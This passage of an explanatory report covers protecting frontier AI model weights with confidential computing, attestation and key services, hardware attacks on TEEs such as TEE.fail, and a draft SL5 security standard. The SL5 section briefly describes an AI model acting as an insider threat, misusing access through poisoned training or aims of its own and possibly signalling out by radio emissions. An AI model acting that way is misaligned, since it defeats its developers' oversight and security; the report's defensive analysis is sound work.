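Customers can run the same kind of check before they send prompts. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls the combination mutual attestation. The developer verifies the TEE before releasing the key, and the customer verifies that the TEE runs the approved model and software.

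Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe two variations. In one, only the accelerator decrypts the weights, and the main processor passes on encrypted data that it can't read, which leaves less software to trust. In the other, an accelerator without its own protection works as an extension of the main processor's TEE. They say this is not fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

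### Trusting the chip maker

NVIDIA creates the accelerators' identities, signs their firmware and publishes the values that the firmware should match. Someone who stole the company's signing keys, or a government that forced the company to use them, could make a malicious device pass every check that relies on those keys. A flaw in the chip or its firmware can also defeat the protection until the company repairs it.

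Outsiders can only partly assess how well the protection works. Gu and colleagues tested the H100's firewall by trying to read about 4.2 million positions in its control area from the host. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what all of those positions do. They also found that commands sent between the processor and the accelerator had encrypted contents, but much of the bookkeeping data around them was unencrypted, so an attacker could follow the activity and might be able to reorder or repeat some commands.

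The leaks they reported involved this bookkeeping, not the weights. But they could not assess the transfers made by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its accelerators, because important parts of it are closed-source. AI programs normally load their weights through CUDA, so developers still rely largely on NVIDIA's assurance that the most important transfer is secure.

Some cloud providers build the security hardware themselves. Amazon, for example, builds the Nitro system and says that its operators have no access to what runs on it. The consultancy NCC Group has reviewed that claim. But a developer that rents Nitro machines relies on Amazon both to run the infrastructure and to make the hardware that signs the attestation, so the TEE can protect the developer much better against a dishonest Amazon technician than against Amazon itself.

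### Trusting the program inside

An attestation identifies the program that is running, but it doesn't show that the program is safe. Suppose the code that reads incoming prompts has a flaw, and a customer finds a prompt that lets them run their own commands inside the TEE. The weights are unencrypted there, so the customer can send them out even though the chip is genuine, the measurements are correct and the key service has followed its policy.

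Outbound data limits help less than usual when a flaw lets weights leave the TEE. The weights arrive first on the host, which confidential computing assumes an attacker may control. A cap at the edge of the data centre could slow a remote thief, but not an administrator who copies the weights to a disk on the server and carries it out. A cap inside the TEE would work against both, unless the flaw also lets the attacker turn it off.

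Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the program small and generic. It should load and run any model, so that it rarely has to change, and include only the libraries it needs. Keeping it small is difficult because an AI serving program usually depends on an operating system and large packages such as PyTorch. A flaw in any of these can expose the weights.

They also want every party to be able to read the source code. The model owner can then look for code that leaks weights, and the customer for code that records prompts. But an intruder on the computer that compiles the code could insert a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source, and the key service would accept the resulting program if the developer approved its measurement. A reproducible build prevents this. Several parties compile the same source separately, and if they all get an identical program, any backdoor would have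 to be in the source or in the tools that they all used.

Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log, export or leak data. Publication would give customers much stronger assurance if they could reproduce the program and match its measurement to the one in the attestation.

### Trusting the key service

The encrypted weights are kept on ordinary cloud storage, where an attacker may be able to copy them easily. Their secrecy then depends on the key, which is far too small for any limit on outbound data to prevent its theft.

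Anyone who can edit the policy that controls the decryption key can in effect read the weights without touching the TEE. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key policy to give himself permission to decrypt them.

The damage an attacker can do depends partly on where the key service runs:

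| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | It may already support rules that release keys only to a TEE | The provider, or someone who takes over the developer's account, can get around the rules |
| A machine that belongs to the developer | The provider can't change the policy | The developer has to build the service securely, check attestations correctly and connect over an outside network |
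| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively rule out the first two locations. Most developers would find the provider's own service easiest, but they would again have to trust the provider to some extent, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary.

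A developer also needs to update the policy after repairing a flaw in its serving program, because the key service still recognises the old version's measurement. An attacker who controls a server can start the old version on genuine hardware, receive the key and exploit the flaw, so removing the old measurement from the policy is as urgent as installing the repair. For especially risky models, the paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

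A thief may also copy the encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. This is a serious danger for secrets that must be kept for decades. It is less serious for weights if freely available models catch up within a year, but a thief who steals the key a week after copying the weights still gets a valuable model.

The design covers inference only, and an unencrypted backup elsewhere would defeat it. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest developers could also train the model inside a TEE, so that even their own staff never hold the unencrypted weights. They could instead harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted copy once they have encrypted the model for use. Either would be a large change for researchers who still work with raw weights.

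### Weights on a customer's own machines

Some customers want to run the model on servers they control rather than send their data to a developer or cloud provider, perhaps because the law requires the data to stay in the country. The customer is then both the data owner and the infrastructure provider, and without technical protection, only a contract keeps them from copying the model. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that Dell and SpaceXAI already use its technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

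In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for this situation. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique saying that it "protects the model from the customer". The release is a developer preview with a software kit and a public test suite.

The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the approved measurements of the serving program and the hardware evidence that the machine must supply. The builder, who owns the model, and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. WCM calls the key service a key broker.

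Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to answer questions about its internal records. The developer approves a version of the serving program and sends the bank encrypted weights. When the bank starts its server, the program requests a single-use challenge from the broker and returns an attestation tied to that challenge and to a fresh public key. The broker checks the following before it releases anything:

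- whether the manifest is the one it already has on record, since otherwise the bank could write a more generous policy and sign it itself
- whether the hardware's certificates and signatures are valid and unrevoked
- whether the evidence is fresh and includes the accelerator, if the policy requires it
- whether the program's measurement is on the approved list

It then seals the key so that only the attested program can open it. If the bank's engineers have changed the program, the measurement doesn't match and they get no key.

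WCM also makes permission temporary. The program must renew it at set intervals or stop serving the model and wipe the key from memory, so the bank can't keep the model running by cutting the connection to the broker. The time limit depends on a reliable clock, but a customer who controls the server may be able to change its time. Letting permission expire also doesn't recover weights that the customer has already extracted.

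In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique acknowledges several limits, including that an approved measurement does not make a program safe. If the approved version includes a function that exports the weights, the customer can use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the guarantee to the model owner fails if anyone else controls the key service and only software rules restrict its use. By that reasoning, the bank should not be its own custodian. NVIDIA's launch sequence has the developer place its keys in an "on-prem" key service. If that means the customer's premises, the developer would need strong hardware protection for the key service.

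The public test suite has 91 checks, and the reference software passes all of them. The checks test whether the software responds correctly to valid and invalid manifests and evidence. In the accompanying demonstration, the broker releases a key for the approved measurement and refuses it for a changed one. These tests are useful because a mistake in this logic could give the key to the wrong program.

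But the tests use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of accelerators. The demonstration runs the broker and the serving program as one ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. It loads no weights and uses no TEE. A pass therefore doesn't show that the protected memory is unreadable or that the program wipes its key. Siddique describes the test run as a self-test, not an independent certification.

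OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. It adds that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. If these claims are correct, the hardware runs show that the process works on real chips, and the matching files make hidden changes during the build less likely. Neither result shows how well the system would resist a customer trying to steal the model. A better test would give an outside team full control of a server like the customer's and several months to try to extract the weights.

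The customer's greatest advantage is that it has the machine. It can open its own server in private and take as long as it likes, while a technician in a rented data centre has to avoid being noticed. If the customer extracts the chip's secret signing key, it can sign false attestations that look genuine. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature can't show whether the key that made it is still inside the chip.

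## How mature confidential computing is

The designs by OPAQUE and by Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume hardware that can hold a large model, run it at an acceptable cost and keep its secrets from anyone with physical access to the machine. By late 2026, NVIDIA's accelerators do the first two well for inference. Most other makers' accelerators have no comparable protection, and researchers with cheap equipment have broken the security of the Intel and AMD processors that NVIDIA's accelerators depend on. Confidential computing is therefore much better at stopping intruders who come in over the network than at stopping people who can open a server.

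### From one chip to a rack

NVIDIA's H100, part of its Hopper generation, was the first GPU to support confidential computing. The feature shipped in July 2023 and became generally available in 2024, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1). It suited models small enough to fit on one chip, because Hopper did not encrypt the links between chips. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

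NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says that servers from the next generation, Blackwell (B200 and B300), can protect up to eight linked accelerators. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold nearly 1.5 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters fits in that memory at one byte per parameter, with room left for customers' conversations, but it doesn't fit at two bytes per parameter.

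In January 2026 NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 main processors. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to extend confidential computing to a whole rack, but that description is of an announcement and doesn't show how well the protection works across 72 chips in practice. Even if each chip had no more memory than a B200, the rack would hold 13 terabytes. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) that NVIDIA began shipping Vera Rubin in August. By late 2026, customers could use Hopper and Blackwell, and the first Rubin systems were arriving.

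The hardware's protection ends at the edge of the rack. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that traffic between racks crosses an ordinary network, which confidential computing doesn't encrypt, and that one unprotected machine in a distributed service breaks the guarantee for the whole service. Developers can encrypt this traffic in software, but confidential mode already slows it down. Network cards can normally read an accelerator's memory directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processors at both ends. A new standard, TDISP, could remove this detour by bringing network cards inside the protected area, but the tested system did not yet support it.

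These limits matter a great deal for training, which spreads one model over thousands of accelerators, but less for inference, because a whole copy of the model can fit in one server or rack.

### What protection costs in speed

NVIDIA says that confidential inference runs at up to 98% of unprotected speed. It tested Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server whose main processor used TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The tests covered 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with prompts of about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. Only two of the 14 tests lost 2% or less, and the average loss was just under 4%, so 96% of unprotected speed is closer to typical. NVIDIA says it also measured how long users wait for the first token, but its results table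 omits this.

Other teams have measured both better and worse results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a modest performance loss on the H100 that shrank with longer prompts and more simultaneous requests. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that waiting times worsened more. The Blackwell benchmark, by the company Confidential.ai, is the most detailed. It compared runs on a single server with and without protection, keeping everything else the same.

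| Measurement | Hardware and model | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server, 397 billion parameters | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tuned software | Four or eight B200s, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% less throughput on four, 3% on eight |
| The same benchmark, standard software | One B200, 8 billion parameters | 34–39% less throughput |
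| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% less throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100, 7 and 30 billion parameters | Waits about 21–30% longer |

The Blackwell benchmark also shows why the results vary so much. Accelerators do arithmetic about as fast in confidential mode as outside it, and nearly all the extra time goes on communication. Each command that sends work from the main processor to the accelerator is encrypted and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, standard software sent about 185 of these commands for every step of text generation. This added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third.

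Developers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the whole step once and replaying it with a single command. In a stripped-down test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Standard software also makes the accelerator wait while each new token travels back to the main processor. When Confidential.ai moved this copying into the background, the performance loss on a single accelerator fell below 1%. As of June 2026, the popular serving programs did not include this change by default, so a developer who simply switches on confidential mode may conclude that it reduces the hardware's capacity by a third.

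Encrypting the links between accelerators takes 10–18% of their bandwidth, which software can't recover. This affects users mainly while the model reads the prompt, so services that give short answers lose the most throughput. Throughput fell by 14% with 256-token answers and by about 1% with 2,048-token answers. Spreading the model over four accelerators instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput, because fewer chips had to exchange data.

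Loading the weights is also slower. Data reached each accelerator at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second in different tests, compared with about 50 without protection. If eight accelerators each loaded an eighth of a one-terabyte model, they would need roughly 12 to 36 seconds instead of two or three, which hardly matters for a server that then runs for weeks.

Confidential mode slows training more. On eight B200s, each training step took 11–13% longer for models of about 40 billion parameters, and 24% longer when one of them trained in a more compact number format. At the lower rates, a 100-day run would take 11 to 13 extra days. The benchmark did not measure traffic between servers, where confidential mode blocks the fast route. Much of a frontier run's traffic passes between servers, so its slowdown would probably be larger.

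Confidential mode also turns off the detailed profiling tools that engineers use to find out why a model is slow, because precise timings can leak information about protected data. Even so, speed is no longer a good reason to leave inference unprotected if a developer has NVIDIA hardware and engineers who can tune the software.

### Other makers' chips

Large developers also use chips from companies other than NVIDIA. Anthropic trains and serves its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's accelerators. In October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom for more chips. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they can target the type of chip with the weakest protection.

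From public documentation, elsiejang1 concluded around the end of 2025 that only NVIDIA appeared to offer a TEE on the accelerator itself:

| Accelerator | What protects the weights | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | A TEE on the accelerator, with its own attestation | Encryption of the accelerator's memory |
| AMD Instinct | An encrypted connection to a TEE on the main processor | A TEE on the accelerator |
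| Google TPUv7 | Checks on startup software, and optional TEEs on the main processor | A TEE on the accelerator |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | The Nitro system, which isolates the server and attests its software before it decrypts the weights | A documented TEE on the accelerator |

*AI Security Priorities* seems to contradict this, because it lists AMD's MI300 and Amazon's Trainium with the H100 as available TEE hardware. But it pairs the MI300 with AMD's processor technology and Trainium with Nitro, so it is probably counting protection provided by the rest of the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic regard this kind of arrangement as a fallback that isn't fully secure. A rule that requires "confidential computing" should specify whether the accelerator needs its own TEE. Otherwise, a developer could comply with any of the chips in the table.

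Google's hardware has lagged behind its safety policy. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's first safety framework listed TPUs with confidential computing among the measures for its highest security level. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative said that TPUs did not yet support it and that more demand might lead the company to plan for it. Customer demand seems to matter, since NVIDIA reportedly began its research because one customer asked. Public standards have not created that demand so far. Guidance on confidential computing from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only CPUs and virtual machines. NIST last updated it in February 2023, a few months before the first H100s with the feature shipped.

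### Physical attacks on the main processor

Each protected accelerator works with a main processor from Intel or AMD, whose memory modules sit in sockets outside the chip. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, so anyone who taps the connection should see only scrambled data. In 2025 two groups of researchers showed that this encryption isn't enough to protect the data. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

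| Attack | Equipment cost | Technology broken | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | The contents of protected memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | The key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel's attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, including those that run AI models.

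Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the universities of Birmingham and Durham developed Battering RAM. Their earlier attack, BadRAM, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, says that Battering RAM defeats those fixes. KU Leuven says that the attacker needs limited physical access to the server's motherboard. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM can both read and change protected memory on Intel machines.

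Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two attacks. WireTap only reads the memory traffic and uses second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Like Battering RAM on Intel machines, it works on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to DDR5, the type in current servers. The researchers built their equipment for less than $1,000 with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which confidential computing is designed to withstand.

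TEE.fail exploits a design choice in server TEEs. When they encrypt memory, the same data in the same place always becomes the same scrambled data, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes. The newer design protects up to a terabyte, which AI needs. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of current processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to keep working for the foreseeable future.

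### A genuine report from another machine

None of these attacks read the accelerator's own memory, but Chuang and colleagues bypassed its protection without doing so. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status and used it to sign false reports about the processor. They could then present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and run AI workloads with no TEE protection.

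For a developer, this could be worse than a leak from one protected server. A key service that accepts such a report releases the decryption key to a machine where the attacker can read everything. The machine then decrypts the weights, so the attacker doesn't need to capture a terabyte of memory traffic piece by piece.

The attack also works well against systems that share one secret among many machines. The researchers demonstrated this on Secret, a blockchain network in which every participating server holds the same master key. They extracted a private key from one server and used it to get the master key. The weights of a popular AI model are likewise copied onto perhaps thousands of servers, so an attacker can pick the least guarded site.

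Developers can make this harder by having the key service accept only particular processors in buildings they trust, so that a forged report from a machine elsewhere would fail. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing checks of this kind. These checks do little against a technician who attacks an approved processor in place. However, fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off, so a developer could treat an unplanned restart as suspicious and inspect the machine before releasing the key again.

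### Outside the vendors' promise

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as flaws they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research did not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

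This is a reasonable position for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the bank mainly worries about hackers and the provider's other customers, and trusts the provider to guard the building. But it leaves a serious gap for a developer defending its weights against a state, which can recruit the person who guards the building. RAND's experts thought leading state-sponsored groups would probably succeed with bribes, and such groups can easily afford a $1,000 device.

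Confidential computing prevents a data-centre technician who has only a keyboard from getting at the weights. If the technician can also open the server, the developer is again relying on locks, cameras and other staff. This is still an improvement, because stealing the weights now takes a visit to the machine, some skill and a risk of being caught on camera, instead of one copy command.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The vendors can't exclude this attack from their threat models as physical, and a developer could reasonably configure its key service to reject Milan processors.

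### What RAND asked for and what exists

In 2024 RAND judged that confidential computing for accelerators might not be "production-ready", but it made the technology an urgent priority because its experts agreed so strongly on its importance. RAND's conditions for SL4, as elsiejang1 summarises them, go well beyond switching it on:

| RAND's condition for SL4 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The TEE protects against physical attacks | Not met by the Intel and AMD processors that host the accelerators |
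| A key created inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights | Hard to achieve, and most designs use an outside key service |
| The TEE runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers | Attestation can enforce it, but serving software is large and hard to audit |

The physical condition is the furthest from being met. RAND observed in 2024 that the H100 had no such protection. Jain and colleagues say that weights still sit unencrypted in the memory of Hopper accelerators and their Blackwell successors, because encrypting them would slow down every calculation. The hardware only restricts who can read that memory. The Blackwell benchmark describes the weights as encrypted in accelerator memory, but it tested only speed and did not check the security claims. Accelerator memory is, however, harder to tap than server memory, because it is in the same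 package as the chip and has no socket for an interposer.

The condition on keys is hard to meet when serving a model at scale. If a key exists in only one TEE, no other server can use it. A developer with 1,000 servers would have to encrypt the weights separately for each one or let the TEEs share keys. If the TEEs share keys, a single broken TEE could expose all of them.

The condition on code depends least on chip makers, because developers choose their own serving programs. With current hardware, confidential computing can be a valuable part of an SL4 system, but it doesn't meet RAND's conditions by itself. The draft SL5 standard requires even more of accelerators.

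### Secure weight modules

*AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware custody of weights, which would replace the TEE with a simpler device called a secure weight module. A TEE deployment depends on dozens of components, any of which can expose the weights if an attacker compromises it. The tamper-resistant module would store the weights and do all the computing on them. It would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, and would do little more than accept a prompt and return an answer.

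Inside the chip, one area of memory would hold the weights, which the developer could write only once. A separate area would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits would connect the two but could not copy weights into the area that outsiders can reach. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Because the design is so limited, engineers might be able to prove certain security properties mathematically, which is impractical for an ordinary accelerator with billions of transistors.

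A hardware security module for weights would have to power and cool a full accelerator inside a sealed case, whereas modules for keys contain fairly simple chips. Leading firms estimate that resistance to state attackers will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. The paper's suggested figure of less than 10% performance loss is a target rather than a measurement.

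Other problems would remain even with a better-engineered case. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so several modules would have to exchange data securely or share one very large enclosure. A chip built for today's model designs could become obsolete when those designs change. The module's answers would still reveal something about the model, and a competitor could train an imitation on them. Researchers have had decades to establish which operations are safe to allow on hardware that protects keys, but no equivalent body of work exists for inference.

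### Scrambling the accelerator's memory

Memory obfuscation is less ambitious and requires far fewer resources. It leaves the weights unencrypted but scatters them, so that a thief who copies the accelerator's memory gets the pieces without their order. AI software normally stores weights in long continuous stretches, roughly in the order the model uses them, which makes a raw copy easy to interpret.

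Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, which changes this with about 300 lines of code and no new hardware. It shuffles the order in which layers load, scatters the weights across memory in two-megabyte blocks and moves the blocks from time to time. It also sends meaningless traffic over the connection between the main processor and the accelerator, to slow down anyone copying memory over it. The serving software keeps a map of where everything is, so the model's answers stay the same.

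Researchers tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S accelerators with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model from a copy of the memory in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. They measured no slowdown in normal use, and each reshuffle took between 1.5 and 3 seconds.

This is promising evidence, though for a narrow claim. The attackers in the test tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. A better way to recognise which pieces belong together might be much faster, and the researchers did not rule one out. They simulated one of the two attacks, tapping the connection to the accelerator, rather than carrying it out with real equipment. The largest model tested was also less than one-thirtieth the size of a trillion-parameter model, although a bigger model has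 more pieces to put in order.

CloakLM also requires trusting the server's operating system and drivers, which confidential computing does not. Anyone who controls them can read the map. For a one-terabyte model in blocks of two megabytes, the map has 500,000 entries and takes up about two megabytes, the size of a photograph, so it is easy to smuggle out. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret, and they present CloakLM as an addition to confidential computing. CloakLM would be most useful against someone who reads an accelerator's memory directly.

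## The draft standard for Security Level 5

Confidential computing does not yet stop someone who can open the server, and a leading state can recruit or plant such a person. A developer that wants to keep its weights from such a state also has to control the building, the network, the staff and the supply of equipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for doing this. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. The task force had about 40 members in May 2025 (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). A year later its technical group alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*).

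The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. It repeats NIST's wording for each control, fills in some of the blanks NIST leaves, and adds guidance. For two-party authorisation, for example, companies should focus on the models and their encryption keys, and one of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian whenever the action involves weights.

The overlay has 43 controls in ten families, compared with 262 controls in RAND's SL3 list. It covers only measures that a company has to plan years ahead, so a company could put all 43 in place and still be well short of SL5. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information.

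### The attacker and the timetable

The draft assumes RAND's strongest class of attacker, a state operation with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. It also treats AI models as possible insider threats. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside the company has access much like an employee's. It might misuse that access because an attacker tampered with its training or because it has learned aims of its own. The draft considers whether an advanced model could send messages by radio. A processor's emissions change with its workload, so a model that controlled the workload might be able to signal to a receiver outside.

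The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. To do that, they need to have the parts that take longest to build already in place. A company can tighten its software permissions in weeks, but it can't easily add radio shielding to a finished data centre, and it can't add a missing security feature to a chip at all. The company therefore has to pay for the preparations before it knows whether it will need them.

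Even 2028 could be too late for SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research unless they change course. Anthropic thinks its own models could have roughly that ability as soon as early 2027.

### Shielded rooms and an isolated network

The design puts the most sensitive systems behind several barriers:

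| Part of the design | Main requirement | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded rooms ("Red Zones") | Construction to US intelligence agencies' rules | Break-ins, eavesdropping and stray radio signals |
| SL5 network | No connection to outside networks | Remote intrusion |
| Staging areas | Screening of all data from outside | Poisoned training data and malicious code |
| Weight enclaves | Only signed code, and a physical cap on outgoing data | Theft by an intruder, employee or model already on the network |
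| Encryptors between sites | Two in a row, from different suppliers | A flaw or backdoor in one of them |
| Staff tiers | Five levels of vetting | Recruited or planted employees |
| Supply-chain checks | Inspection of parts and suppliers | Counterfeit or altered equipment |

Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone. The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with sound insulation, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following them in. Phones and other wireless devices must stay outside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible, or within fifteen if it is locked in approved containers. Running servers can't be locked in such containers, so the five-minute limit seems to apply to them.

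The room also stops the radio signals that all electronics emit from escaping. Inside the weight enclaves, the draft requires the racks to have a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Intelligence agencies have long experience with shielded offices and computer rooms, but a frontier cluster needs far more electricity and cooling, and every cable and pipe has to pass through the barrier without leaving a gap. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

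The network can span several sites, but it has no link to the internet. Isolation fails if staff carry infected files inside, which is how malware has reached other isolated networks on USB drives. The draft therefore requires all outside data to pass through a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for malicious code and for content designed to corrupt or manipulate an AI model. People review what the software flags, or a sample of it. If a developer collected ten billion documents and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would face ten million harmless documents, so they could read only a sample.

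This screening is one of the weakest parts of the design. According to the draft, even the best available methods for detecting such content do not stop sophisticated attackers, and companies should invest in research. A state that got poisoned data past the screening could try to use the company's own model as an insider.

Traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in a row, each from a different supplier. If a state has a backdoor in one supplier's product, the other still protects the data. But the draft counts any two manufacturers as different suppliers, so two products built around the same chip or code library would comply and could share a flaw. Traffic from a weight enclave that leaves a Red Zone must also travel in hardened or alarmed conduit, even when encrypted. Ordinary intelligence-agency rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

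### Inside a weight enclave

A weight enclave is a smaller isolated network that holds the protected models and every system that must read their weights directly, such as training and inference systems. Other machines on the SL5 network can send requests to the models but cannot read the weights.

The SL5 draft allows only tested and signed code to run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. At SL3, RAND would let researchers try anything on the weights in a room with no outside connections. Under the SL5 draft, a researcher who wants to study a model's internals writes her program outside the enclave, has it tested and signed, and sends it in. If it fails because of a bug that appears only with the full-sized model, she fixes it outside and goes through testing again. A day of trial and error could become weeks of reviews unless the company automates most of the testing.

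The draft includes measures meant to preserve some speed in the rest of the SL5 network. A protected model can design experiments and write the code for them, and the code then runs outside the enclave in a confined environment with few privileges. This suits experiments on small models but doesn't help with experiments that need the protected weights.

Anthropic's limit on outbound data fails if an intruder can change the setting. The draft instead requires hardware that cannot send data faster than a fixed rate, so that neither an administrator nor a model with full control of the software could raise the limit. The right rate depends on the model's size and how long the weights must stay secret, and the draft does not specify a figure.

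At ten kilobytes a second, an enclave could send out about 2,500 tokens a second, enough for 50 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. If nine-tenths of what a model writes is reasoning, removing it raises the number to 500. The company could also send out a summary of an experiment instead of the raw results.

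This assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that a company needs other controls where they are not. Synthetic training data could be one such case. A trillion tokens of text written by one model to train the next take up about four terabytes, while the model itself might take up one. The company would have to train the next model in the same enclave or move the text out on encrypted drives.

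### Training at one site

Each weight enclave must be in a single physical facility. A company may have several enclaves, but it may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer too large for the outbound limit must be carried on an encrypted drive under guard.

For inference this is a minor inconvenience, because the developer delivers a drive to each site only when it introduces a new model. Training is harder if it is split between sites. Each site calculates adjustments to all the weights, and in ordinary training the sites combine these adjustments at every step. Each site's adjustments are about as large as the model itself.

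If two sites combined one terabyte of adjustments only once a day, each would still have to send nearly 12 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief who took over the connection could send out the whole model in a day. A courier could carry the adjustments on drives instead, but only if the training method tolerated such infrequent exchanges.

Compression might eventually solve this problem. If engineers could compress the adjustments a hundredfold but thieves could not compress the weights, a connection sized for the daily exchange would need 100 days to carry the weights. The draft would still have to drop its ban on direct connections. It describes training across sites as a key open question, and the SL5 Task Force kept the single-facility rule when it updated the text in June 2026.

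It is also unclear how large a facility can be. The draft has rules for connections between buildings, so a campus might count as one facility. The draft does not yet settle whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack. If a campus counts as one facility, the rule might barely affect a developer that can fit its largest training run on one campus, but a stricter reading could limit the size of that developer's models.

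### A model the public cannot reach

The SL5 network has no components that the public can reach, but most developers earn their money by letting the public use their models. The draft is mainly about developers' internal work. A researcher's profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI researchers, describes the task force's goal as protecting developers' "core internal operations". Lower-risk models can stay outside the enclaves.

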